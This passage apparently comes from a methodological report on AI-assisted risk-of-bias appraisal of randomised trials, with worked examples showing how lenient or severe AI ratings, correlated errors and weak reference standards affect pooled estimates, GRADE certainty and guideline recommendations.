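| Workflow | When a person sees the AI rating | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts and a person checks | Before forming a view | Wrong drafts that look plausible; flaws described in parts of the paper that nobody reads |
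| AI as second independent reviewer | After recording a rating | Errors that the person and the AI both make; correct AI ratings that the person rejects |
| AI as a flag for disagreement | After the human reviewers have agreed | Errors that the people and the AI share; correct flags that the people dismiss |
| AI alone | Never | All of the AI's errors |

A checker can do as well as an independent reviewer if she reads the paper as though the AI's draft did not exist, but this is hard to do and hard for others to verify. Having her record her own rating before she sees the AI's prevents anchoring, but it requires a full assessment, which takes up most of the time saved. In the TRoB-1 workflow, the clinician also chose which parts of the paper the model read. If she overlooked a sentence about patients dropping out, the model could not find it either.

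Using AI as the second reviewer protects against an error only if the person and the AI don't both make it. If a reviewer misses 4 of 20 flawed trials, a model misses 8, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same one or two. If the model's 8 include all 4 of the reviewer's, all 4 get through, as they would have without the model. A second run of the same model is usually a weaker check than a different reviewer, because it tends to repeat the first run's mistakes.

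*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* suggests that a model could replace the second reviewer, partly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 83% of signalling questions correctly, while human raters in an earlier study had an agreement of only 0.16. These figures cannot be compared, because the first is a percentage of correct answers and the second is a kappa. The three reviewers in the same study had an agreement of 0.57 on overall ratings for the effect of assignment.

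Replacing one of two human reviewers with a model also changes how a team settles disagreements. The remaining reviewer can dismiss the model's rating without having to convince a colleague, which leaves her judging her own work. A team could reduce this problem by sending disagreements to another person.

When AI is used to flag ratings for a second look, human reviewers do their usual work and then recheck the ratings the AI disagrees with. This adds work, especially if the model disagrees often. In the test by Gandhi and colleagues, o3 and the human panel gave different overall ratings to 27 of 50 trials, so the panel would have had to recheck more than half of them. The extra work can be worthwhile. In the study of PFAS by Adam and colleagues, an expert rechecked the clearest disagreements between AI and human ratings and disagreed with the human rating in about half of them. But reviewers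 don't recheck the ratings on which they and the AI agree, so mistakes they share with the AI remain.

Disagreements between models and experts can also reveal a badly worded question. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models apply a reporting checklist of 21 yes-or-no items to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that experts had already rated. On one item, the models matched the experts only about 10% of the time. Random answers would match about half the time, so the models probably interpreted the question differently from the experts.

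The researchers then rewrote the ambiguous items, for instance by splitting questions that asked two things at once, and agreement rose. But they used the models' answers to decide what to rewrite, and they matched the old expert ratings to the new items instead of collecting new ones. The rise therefore does not show that two people would agree more often with the new checklist. Still, the approach may be a low-effort way to find items that a team should discuss before starting.

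If AI works alone, nobody can catch its errors. Gandhi and colleagues judged o3 unsuitable as a sole assessor after it identified fewer than half of the trials their panel had rated high risk.

### How much time assistance saves

The most striking time saving comes from *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, in which Claude took an average of 1.9 minutes per trial and human reviewers took 31.5, a reduction of 94%. Claude's time does not include any human checking of its assessments. Neither do the times Lai and colleagues reported in 2024, which were 77 seconds per trial for ChatGPT and 53 for Claude. If a reviewer has to read the whole paper to check the answers, she will spend much of the saved half-hour doing so.

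Faster assessments can also be less accurate. The researchers who tested Claude found that it did better when it answered one signalling question at a time, but they did not use this method, partly because it was tedious and would have defeated the aim of a rapid assessment.

Li, Chen and colleagues did include the time spent checking. The two clinicians needed 455 and 488 minutes for the 24 trials, including the model's running time, while the two experienced reviewers had needed 947 and 1,088 minutes by hand. That is about 20 minutes per trial instead of about 42. The saving may be smaller in practice, because the manual reviewers were different people and could consult protocols and registry entries. TRoB-1 also leaves out selective reporting, which a review team would still have to assess by hand.

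The first clinician spent 330 minutes choosing passages and 52 minutes checking the output, and computing took another 73 minutes. Checking took about 20 seconds per rating, which is long enough to compare a quotation with a passage one has just read, but not to search the rest of the paper for something that contradicts it. Choosing passages took most of the time, so a model that found them itself could save much more time, but the clinician would then have read less of the paper before judging the draft.

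Assistance could improve reviewers' work without shortening it. The experts using *ROBoto2* reported spending the time they saved on finding and judging more evidence, but the developers did not measure whether this improved the ratings.

### Cochrane's platform study

Cochrane is running a larger study of AI assistance called CESAR. It chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, but stresses that this is not an endorsement. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform design in which several tools share one human-only comparison group and researchers can drop weak tools or add new ones as results come in. This should help when companies replace models before anyone publishes a test of them.

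CESAR covers screening abstracts, screening full papers and extracting data, but not appraising risk of bias. Good results would therefore not show that either tool can judge a trial's trustworthiness. However, Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?* that the design allows researchers to add more stages of a review later.

*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides by lead investigator Gartlehner, describes a planned study. Some of its methods would suit a trial of evidence appraisal. The researchers plan to randomly assign the tools across 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. They will measure the time from the start of a task until someone has verified the output, including the time spent checking. They will also trace how errors affect pooled results and certainty ratings.

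Surviving CESAR's interim analysis will not in itself show that a tool is as good as human reviewers, because the rules for dropping a tool are lenient. In data extraction, for example, a tool is dropped if its sensitivity is below 90%, or if the *upper* end of the 95% confidence interval is below 98%. A tool with an estimated sensitivity of 92% and an interval reaching 99% would stay. In an ordinary non-inferiority trial, such as the one of RobotReviewer, the worse end of the interval has to meet the standard.

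Gartlehner also discloses that RTI International, one of his employers, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal relationship with either tool.

Cochrane expected the study's results in the latter part of 2026. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) wrote about the study in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* on 14 October, but no results seem to have been published by early December.

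## How lenient ratings change pooled results and decisions

A wrong rating harms patients only by affecting people's decisions. Reviewers use ratings to decide which trials to combine and how far to trust the pooled estimate, the single effect size they get from combining them. A guideline panel then uses that estimate to help decide whether to recommend the treatment. Missing a flaw does little harm if the flaw barely changed the trial's result, so the harm from lenient ratings depends on how far the results of flawed trials tend to be from the truth.

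### How much flawed trials exaggerate effects

Researchers estimate bias by comparing flawed and sound trials of the same treatment within a meta-analysis, then repeating the comparison across hundreds of meta-analyses. They can't directly measure the bias in a single trial because they don't know the treatment's true effect. They express the gap between flawed and sound trials as a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio below 1 means the treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome. If the sound trials have an odds ratio of 0.80 and the flawed ones 0.72, the ratio is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, which means the flawed trials exaggerate the benefit by making the odds ratio 10% lower.

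The BRANDO project (Savović, Jones and colleagues, 2012, *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates*) combined seven earlier collections of this kind, covering 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses. Trained methodologists had assessed those trials. The ROBES project (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*) instead used the RoB 1 ratings that Cochrane's reviewers had published for 2,443 trials in 228 meta-analyses.

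| Flaw (present or unclear) | BRANDO, all outcomes | BRANDO, subjective outcomes | ROBES, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Blinding | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Missing outcome data | not assessed | not assessed | 0.98 |

The overall BRANDO figure for concealment comes from the project's journal article of the same title. Only the missing-data ratio is statistically compatible with no average effect.

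Individual trials vary widely around these averages. For unblinded trials with subjective outcomes, BRANDO estimated an average bias of −0.25 on the log scale (the logarithm of 0.78), with a between-trial standard deviation of 0.37. If the biases follow a bell curve, about one in four such trials understates the benefit. Reviewers therefore can't correct a flawed trial's result by subtracting the average exaggeration.

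The ROBES result offers some reassurance about routine ratings, since trials with worse ratings reported larger benefits. Savović, Turner and colleagues point out that inconsistent ratings may have hidden part of this effect. Suppose half of all trials have a flaw that exaggerates the benefit by 20%, and reviewers pass one in five flawed trials and flag one in five sound ones. Then 80% of the trials they flag are flawed, but so are 20% of the trials they pass. The gap between the two groups shrinks to 60% of its true size on the log scale, so the exaggeration appears to be only 12.5%.

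In ROBES, trials rated "high" or "unclear" risk of bias for blinding exaggerated effects on death by 17%, which is hard to explain by the lack of blinding itself. Knowing the treatment cannot change whether an assessor records a death, although it could change what other care patients get. Perhaps unblinded trials also tend to be weaker in other ways. Adjusting for the other three domains reduced the exaggeration to 13%, and it was no longer statistically clear.

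#### Does blinding matter?

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no average effect of blinding across 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses. Earlier studies had mostly relied on the vague label "double-blind". The team behind this project, called MetaBLIND, worked out separately whether patients, staff and outcome assessors knew which treatment was given, and wrote to some trial investigators when their papers were unclear.

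For unblinded assessors judging subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.86 to 1.18. That interval allows for an average exaggeration of at most 14%, which makes this result harder to dismiss than the one for unblinded patients reporting their own outcomes. The ratio for patients was 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34), which is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, and it rose to 1.10 when trials with unclear blinding were left out.

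However, trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients suggest a much larger effect. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of such trials, which found that unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average. Differences between trials cannot explain that gap, because both assessors judged the same patients. But these trials are rare, and investigators may choose the design where they most expect blinding to matter. Conversely, comparisons between trials may hide a real effect. Pragmatic trials, which test treatments under everyday conditions, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would offset any exaggeration. The MetaBLIND team recommends that reviewers keep assessing blinding until someone has repeated its study.

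Two later reviews of this literature differ sharply on the effect of not blinding patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) puts the ratio at 0.85, with low certainty. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 0.36 for outcomes that patients report themselves, which would mean that unblinded trials exaggerate the benefit by nearly two-thirds.

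The 0.36 probably comes from very few trials. Moustgaard and colleagues cite a review of 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to blinded and unblinded parts of the same study. In the trials of complementary medicine, lack of blinding exaggerated effects by 0.56 standard deviations. Multiplying this by π/√3, the usual conversion to a log odds ratio, gives 1.02, which corresponds to an odds ratio of exp(−1.02), or 0.36. If the figure comes from those trials, it may not apply to an ordinary drug trial.

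The evidence on randomisation is more consistent. Wang, Parpia and colleagues put the ratio at 0.94 for poor sequence generation and 0.92 for poor concealment, and the MetaBLIND data also suggested about 10% exaggeration without adequate concealment. Many individual studies still find no clear effect. According to *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, 11 of 18 studies with yes-or-no outcomes linked concealment problems to significantly larger effects, compared with 5 of 15 for double-blinding. A missed flaw in randomisation therefore typically exaggerates a trial's benefit by 5% to 10%. The effect of a missed flaw in blinding is harder to predict, because it may be absent or large depending on the outcome.

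### A treatment that does nothing

Suppose a review includes ten equally large trials of a useless treatment. Six are sound and give a risk ratio of 1.00, meaning patients are as likely to die with the treatment as without it. The other four are flawed and give 0.75, an apparent 25% reduction in deaths. The standard error, which measures how much chance affects a result, is 0.12 on the log scale for each trial.

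The reviewers plan to exclude every trial at high risk of bias and average the rest. Because the trials are the same size, the pooled result is the plain average of the log risk ratios, and its standard error is 0.12 divided by the square root of the number of trials. If the reviewers exclude all four flawed trials, the average is 0 on the log scale, a risk ratio of 1.00. If a lenient assessor catches only one, three flawed trials stay in and the average is 3 × (−0.288) / 9 = −0.096, a risk ratio of 0.91.

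| Assessor | Trials in the pool | Pooled risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 sound | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) |
| Misses one flawed trial | 6 sound, 1 flawed | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
| Misses two | 6 sound, 2 flawed | 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01) |
| Lenient: misses three | 6 sound, 3 flawed | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) |
| Misses all four | 6 sound, 4 flawed | 0.89 (0.83 to 0.96) |
| Severe: catches all four but also excludes three sound trials | 3 sound | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15) |

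The lenient assessor's interval excludes 1, so the review reports a statistically significant benefit that does not exist. If 100 in every 1,000 untreated patients die, the treatment appears to save nine of them. The interval is also narrower than the correct one, because the flawed trials add data as well as bias. Readers cannot tell from this result that it is wrong. The severe assessor still gets the right estimate, but with a wider interval, from which readers can see that the question is open.

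These flawed trials exaggerate the benefit more than average. If they exaggerated it by 13%, BRANDO's average for blinding, the lenient assessor would get 0.95 (0.88 to 1.03), which few people would act on. A larger review would not solve the problem. With 40 trials in the same proportions and the same share of errors, the result would be 0.95 (0.92 to 0.99), a smaller false benefit that is again statistically significant.

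The choice of statistical method matters less here. Many reviewers use a random-effects model, which widens the interval when trials disagree. In the original example, the lenient assessor's interval under a common version of this model would run from 0.83 to just under 1.00, which still excludes 1.

The severe assessor loses only precision because the three sound trials she wrongly excludes have the same result as the three she keeps. In other reviews, the results could differ. For instance, a model that marks down short reports could mostly exclude older trials, and the treatment might have worked differently in the patients they enrolled.

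### The same ratings under GRADE

Many reviewers pool all the trials, including high-risk ones, and use GRADE to lower their certainty in the result if too much of the evidence is flawed. *Core GRADE 4* describes a version in which reviewers first add up the weight of the high-risk trials, meaning their share of influence on the pooled result.

If high-risk trials dominate, reviewers pool all the trials and lower the certainty. Suggested thresholds for "dominate" are at least 55% or more than 65% of the weight. Otherwise, reviewers compare the high-risk and low-risk trials. If the results differ substantially, they use only the low-risk trials. If the results are similar, they use all the trials. They don't lower the certainty for risk of bias in either of these last two cases.

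Applied to the ten trials, and assuming there is no other reason to lower the certainty, the rule gives:

| Assessor | Weight rated high risk | What the reviewers do | Result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | Find a clear difference and use the low-risk trials | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) | High |
| Lenient | 10% | Find no clear difference and pool all ten | 0.89 (0.83 to 0.96) | High |
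| Severe | 70% | Pool all ten and lower the certainty | 0.89 (0.83 to 0.96) | Moderate |

With lenient ratings, the nine trials rated low-risk average 0.91, because three of them are flawed. The one flawed trial the assessor caught, at 0.75, is not clearly different from that average (p = 0.13), so it goes back into the pool. Leniency therefore also weakens the comparison meant to reveal bias. Reviewers who still consider the gap important would pool only the nine trials and report 0.91. Either way, the review reports a false benefit with high certainty.

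When reviewers excluded high-risk trials, the severe ratings only made the pooled result less precise. Under GRADE, however, the three wrongly flagged trials push the share of high-risk trials past the threshold, so the reviewers pool all the trials, including the four flawed ones that the assessor correctly identified. They report the same false benefit of 0.89, but with moderate certainty instead of high.

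That reduction may not be enough to protect patients. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) say that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. Moderate certainty in a false benefit could therefore still support a strong recommendation. To avoid this, a panel would have to notice for itself that the three trials rated low risk found no benefit.

A slightly less severe assessor who wrongly flags only one sound trial would do no such damage. Half the weight is then at high risk, so the comparison goes ahead and the reviewers get a pooled result of 1.00 (0.90 to 1.11). If she wrongly flags two, 60% of the weight is at high risk, which is between the two suggested thresholds. The reviewers then get 1.00 if they use the higher threshold and 0.89 if they use the lower one.

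The rule has a sensible purpose, which is to stop reviewers from relying on a few small trials. In a *Core GRADE 4* example, reviewers studied whether adding the antibiotic azithromycin to dental cleaning reduced bleeding gums. The only low-risk trial had 28 patients and an interval that ran from substantial benefit to large harm. The reviewers pooled it with three high-risk trials, which carried 85% of the weight, and lowered their certainty. But the rule works as intended only if the share of trials rated high risk is about right.

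#### Where to put the middle category

Core GRADE classes each trial as either low or high risk, so a team using RoB 2 has to decide where "some concerns" belongs. Counting it as high risk can make a lenient assessor severe. Claude 2 rarely used "high" in the test by Eisele-Metzger and colleagues, but if "some concerns" counts as high risk, its ratings put 18 of the 22 trials that Cochrane had rated "high" in the high-risk group, along with half of those Cochrane had rated "low".

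Teams also differ on how many flaws make a whole trial high risk. *Core GRADE 4* cites one review that required a single high-risk item, another that required two of seven and a third that required three of eight. A model that misses one flaw could change a trial's rating in the first review and make no difference in the third. No evidence can settle which threshold is right, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and *Core GRADE 4* concludes that we are "unlikely ever to know".

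### Which error costs more

Leniency looks worse than severity in the example partly because the treatment is useless. Suppose instead that it works, and the six sound trials find a risk ratio of 0.88. If the flawed trials exaggerate the benefit by the same proportion as before, they find 0.66. Under the policy of excluding high-risk trials, the results are:

| Assessor | Useless treatment | Treatment that works |
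|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) | 0.88 (0.80 to 0.97) |
| Lenient | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) | 0.80 (0.74 to 0.86) |
| Severe | 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15) | 0.88 (0.77 to 1.01) |

Now the severe assessor can do more harm. Her interval includes 1, so a panel may decide that the benefit is unproven and not recommend a treatment that would save 12 of every 1,000 patients. The lenient assessor's review supports the treatment but overestimates the number saved, at 20 per 1,000. That could still mislead a panel that would accept a risky operation to save 20 patients but not 12.

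Whether lenient or severe ratings do more harm depends on the decision. For an expensive or dangerous new treatment, leniency is the more serious error, because a false finding of benefit would expose many patients to harm. For a cheap, safe treatment of a deadly disease, severity is the more serious error, because withholding a treatment that works does much more harm than using one that doesn't. Severity can also delay treatment, because investigators may run another trial to answer a question that the sound evidence had already settled.

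In both situations, leniency is harder to notice than excessive strictness. People have more reason to recheck a result with a wide interval or a lowered certainty rating than one with a narrow interval and high certainty.

The direction of the bias also matters, and it can differ between outcomes. *Core GRADE 4* describes unblinded trials that added primaquine to malaria treatment. Patients given primaquine had fewer recorded side effects. Doctors who know a patient is taking an extra drug are more likely to blame it for symptoms, so the lack of blinding would have made primaquine look less safe. The reviewers therefore had no reason to lower their certainty that it did not add side effects. An assessor that flags missing blinding without considering which way it biases the result could make good safety evidence look weak.

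### From flawed trials to guidelines

Ratings have changed the answer in real reviews too. *Core GRADE 4* describes a review of corticosteroids for people in hospital with pneumonia. The drugs shortened the hospital stay by 1.0 day in three trials at low risk of bias (1,288 patients) and by 4.4 days in six trials at high risk (359 patients). The reviewers based their conclusion on the low-risk trials alone.

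The low-risk trials carried 69% of the weight, so pooling all nine trials would have given a reduction of roughly two days, twice the more trustworthy estimate from the low-risk trials. The evidence that the two groups of trials differed was borderline (p = 0.045). If an assessor had rated one or two of the high-risk trials as low-risk, the difference might not have been statistically significant, and the reviewers might have pooled all nine.

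*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,330 retracted trials and found 312 of them in the meta-analyses of 847 systematic reviews. A retraction is different from a lenient rating, and 62% of the reviews were published before any trial they included was retracted. But the trials show how an unreliable study can reach a recommendation, and in the cases below, people, not AI systems, accepted them.

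Removing the retracted trials from 3,902 of the meta-analyses changed the direction of the effect in 8.4%, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and its size by more than half in 15.7%. Results changed more often in small meta-analyses, as one would expect when each trial carries more weight.

Bad data may not explain all of these changes. Removing any trial leaves less evidence, which alone can make a result lose statistical significance. The direction changed about as often when journals had retracted the trials for reasons unrelated to data (8.0%) as when there were data problems (8.5%). Significance also changed at similar rates (16.0% and 15.7%). Removing an equal number of sound trials would show how much of the change is due to having less evidence.

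In 68 of the reviews, the retracted trials had substantially altered at least one result, usually by reversing its direction and changing its significance. Xu and colleagues found 157 guidelines and similar documents that drew on those reviews. Four of their examples, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

| Comparison and outcome | With retracted trials | Without them | What the guideline did |
|---|---|---|---|
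| Droperidol against granisetron: nausea | 19 trials, risk ratio 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77) | 3 trials, 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33) | Cited the review but did not use this result |
| Placebo against droperidol: dizziness | 8 trials, risk ratio 1.01 (0.40 to 2.54) | No trials left | Called the safety of anti-nausea drugs well established |
| Letrozole against clomiphene: number of dominant follicles | 4 trials, difference −0.40 (−1.68 to 0.89) | 3 trials, 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23) | Advised against offering letrozole's class of drugs alone for unexplained infertility |
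| ACE inhibitors against placebo: walking distance | 4 trials, difference 126 (−95 to 346) | 2 trials, −47 (−71 to −24) | No guideline found |

Droperidol and granisetron are both used to prevent nausea after surgery. The 2006 review found significantly more nausea with droperidol, but that finding did not hold once 16 of the 19 trials were removed. The 2014 guideline did not use this comparison, but it relied on "valid meta-analyses" for its general statement about safety, and every trial behind the dizziness figure has since been retracted. Other evidence may well support the statement, so the case shows a gap in the evidence but does not prove any danger.

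It is also debatable whether the letrozole case affected care. The guideline advised against the drug class because it offered no benefit over clomiphene. With the retracted trial excluded, letrozole produced slightly more dominant follicles (the ones likely to release an egg) than clomiphene. But a difference of 0.2 follicles does not show that more couples would have a baby, so the recommendation could still be right.

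In the last two rows of the table, the retracted trials hid an effect. Their results differed so much from those of the other trials that the interval became too wide to support any conclusion. With the retracted trials included, patients taking ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, seemed to walk further than those on placebo. Without them, patients on the drugs walked significantly less far. Including bad trials can therefore hide a harm as well as create a false appearance of benefit.

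More than three-quarters of the retracted trials never entered a review. Xu and colleagues somewhat overstate the spread when they conclude that a single retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, because that average covers only the 312 trials that entered one. Once a retracted trial is in a review, however, it tends to stay there. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

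### When assessors share an error

Suppose two assessors each miss 30% of flawed trials. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But if the second assessor is another run of the same AI model, it will tend to miss the same trials, and both may miss nearly 30%. In general, if each assessor misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

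*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.3, a correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5% and a correlation of 0.9 gives 27.9%.

The difference is larger for a whole review than for a single trial. In the example of the useless treatment, the false benefit became statistically significant when at least three of the four flawed trials got through. If each trial has a 9% chance of getting through, this happens in about 0.3% of reviews. If each has a 30% chance, it happens in about 8.4%, roughly 30 times as often.

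Both calculations assume that missing one trial does not make the model more likely to miss the next. But a model may consistently miss a particular flaw, such as people dropping out for reasons related to the treatment. If all four trials have that flaw, the model will miss all four, and running it again will not help, just as voting across five runs did not help GPT-5-mini in the test by Adam and colleagues.

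People share errors too, because some flaws are harder to see, so 9% is optimistic for two human reviewers. If half the flaws are obvious and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while half are subtle and each misses 50%, each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but 13% of flaws are missed by both. Colleagues who trained together will probably do worse. Using two different AI models may also help less than it seems, because they can make the same mistakes about trials, as they can about news outlets.

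The problem grows when many teams use the same model. Suppose 1,000 reviews each examine a useless treatment with ten trials like those in the example. If human teams rate the trials and one team in five is as lenient as the assessor who missed three flawed trials, 200 reviews report a false benefit. If every team relies on one model instead, all 1,000 reviews report a false benefit when the model is equally lenient, and none do when it is accurate. Relying on one model removes the variation between human teams, which limits how wrong the whole literature can be.

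If review teams used the same model, readers would also lose a useful warning sign. When two human teams rate the same trial differently, as they often did in Cochrane's reviews of high blood pressure, readers can see that at least one team may be wrong. With a shared model, their ratings would mostly have matched, and the agreement would have looked like reliability. A guideline panel that found the same benefit in three reviews could then treat them as independent confirmation, even if all three repeated the same error.

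A consistent error in ratings is easier to correct than many different ones. If experts recheck a sample of one model's ratings and find that it overlooks missing data, every team that used the model can revisit its ratings on that point. Someone would have to check each team separately to find the same mistake among human reviewers. This works only if each team records the exact model version and prompt, because an update can change how lenient a model is.

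## What standard AI appraisal should meet

A review team has to decide how accurate a model's ratings need to be before relying on them. When Cochrane invited reviewers to a survey on this question in 2025, it acknowledged that there was no consensus on how correct a review should be even when only humans work on it.

A team could require a model to match published ratings, to agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other, or to do no worse than a second human reviewer. The team could also test whether the model identifies results that later prove exaggerated, or whether using the model would change the review's conclusion.

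### Matching human ratings

Most tests of AI appraisal count how often the AI matches human ratings, which assumes the human ratings are correct. Suppose 30% of trials are truly at high risk of bias. Suppose also that each human reviewer flags 70% of these trials and passes 80% of the others, and that reviewers' errors are unrelated.

Two such reviewers both say "high" for 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 17.5% of trials. They both say "low" for 0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 47.5%, so they agree on 65%. Each calls 35% of trials "high", which makes chance agreement 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.65 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.23, which is in the range found in tests of RoB 2.

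A perfect assessor matches one of these reviewers only when she is right, which is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 77% of the time. Its kappa is 0.48, merely "moderate" on the usual scale. It also seems to miss 40% of the high-risk trials, because 40% of her "high" ratings are false alarms. Other assessors compare with the same reviewer as follows:

| Assessor | True sensitivity | True specificity | Matches the reviewer | κ |
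|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 77% | 0.48 |
| Second human | 70% | 80% | 65% | 0.23 |
| Lenient model | 40% | 95% | 68% | 0.19 |
| Model that rates everything "low" | 0% | 100% | 65% | 0 |
| Model that repeats the reviewer's rating half the time and otherwise rates like a second human | 70% | 80% | 82.5% | 0.62 |

The lenient model misses 60% of flawed trials, twice as many as a human, yet it agrees with the reviewer more often than a second human would. The model in the last row is no more accurate than a human, but it agrees with the reviewer more often than the perfect assessor does because it repeats some of her mistakes. A real model could repeat her mistakes if it had learned from her published ratings, or if researchers had adjusted its prompt until it followed her rules.

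Requiring AI to match published ratings can therefore favour the wrong model. Very low agreement is still a warning, because any assessor that was as accurate as the humans in this example, and whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would reach a kappa of 0.23.

Doubtful labels also make good and bad assessors hard to tell apart. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that when labels are only 60% certain, any assessor's expected accuracy is about 60%. In a sample of 100, the score will fall between 50% and 70% about 97% of the time. In the paper's experiments, models outperformed humans on uncertain items even though they were much weaker on items with reliable labels. Researchers should therefore report a model's score separately for trials where experts agreed and trials where they disagreed.

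### Improving the reference

The simplest remedy is to use more reviewers. If three reviewers from the example vote on each trial, a perfect assessor matches the majority 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. With five reviewers, the figures rise to 91% and 0.79. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the reviewers share.

Scoring a model against a panel's single answer makes sense only for questions that have a right answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) separates criteria on which disagreement signals an error, such as whether a medical note preserved an emergency instruction, from criteria on which clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether the note is complete enough. It recommends resolving disagreements on the first kind and recording them on the second. RoB 2 contains both kinds. Whether the sequence was random is a matter of fact, but reviewers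 can reasonably differ on whether knowing the treatment influenced reports of pain. If a panel forces a single answer to that question, a model can lose marks for a defensible judgement.

Another remedy is adjudication, in which someone re-examines the disputed cases without knowing which rating came from the model. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for marking the work of AI agents, provides a useful procedure. Annotators labelled 120 episodes without seeing any automated verdict, then met to resolve disagreements in 62 of them. They wrote down a justification for each decision and kept the original labels, which lets other researchers measure how well the annotators agreed before they talked.

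Adjudicating only the disagreements between a person and a model overstates the accuracy of both. Suppose the model is exactly as accurate as the human reviewer in the example, and a faultless adjudicator decides the 35% of trials on which they differ. The person and the model still agree on a wrong rating for 5.5% of trials, and the final reference counts those ratings as correct. The model then appears to catch 79% of high-risk trials when it actually catches 70%. The adjudicator also has to check a random sample of the agreed ratings to measure this effect.

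Statisticians can also treat the truth as unknown and use a latent class model to estimate it from how reviewers' judgements agree. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns: the share of trials that are truly high risk, and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. The data give only three independent figures: how often both say "high", how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. Three reviewers give seven figures for seven unknowns, just enough for an estimate, and four give fifteen figures for nine unknowns, which leaves some information for checking the model's assumptions.

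The method's main assumption is that reviewers' errors are unrelated, and its estimates can be badly wrong if they are related. Suppose the three reviewers are one person and two runs of a model that always gives the same answers. The method will rate the model as perfect because its two runs never disagree. If the person and the model are equally accurate, the method will estimate the person's sensitivity at 50% when it is really 70%.

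### Replacing one reviewer

A team may only need to know whether a model can replace one human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers set aside each person in turn and calculate the share of items on which the model's rating fits the remaining people's ratings at least as well as that person's does. They also calculate the share on which the person's rating fits at least as well as the model's. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's, after a deduction from the person's share for the cost and effort of human work. It passes if it beats at least half of the people. On nine of ten datasets of language and image tasks, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompt.

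*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to items that different people have rated, as is usual with published risk-of-bias ratings. It repeatedly draws three or more human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's and measures how agreement changes. By default, a model passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than a tenth. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. The test often needed only about 100 items.

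Trial appraisal may not meet the method's minimum requirement. Omar and colleagues recommend the method only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for the model to preserve. Reviewers in the example barely qualify at 0.23, and the four raters in the 2020 test of RoB 2 would fall short with a kappa of 0.16.

Neither test reliably detects a lenient model. In the example, a model that rates everything "low" matches each human exactly as often as another human does. It would pass the basic version of the test by Calderon and colleagues, given enough trials and any allowance for cost, although they describe a modification for unbalanced ratings. The method of Omar and colleagues would reject that model, because adding it to a panel of three reduces agreement from 0.23 to 0.02. But the model that misses 60% of flawed trials reduces agreement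 only to 0.19, and the default margin allows a fall to 0.15. With a large enough sample, this model would pass both tests.

Both tests also reward a model for sharing people's mistakes and penalise one that reads more carefully.

A stricter version of the replacement standard compares the final ratings of two human reviewers with those of one human and a model, as judged by someone who doesn't know which pair produced them. This tests whether the second reviewer catches what the first one missed, which is the most important part of the role. If two people each miss 30% of flawed trials and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same flawed trial 9% of the time. A model whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the person's would have to miss only about 14% of flawed trials, roughly half the human rate, to match that 9%.

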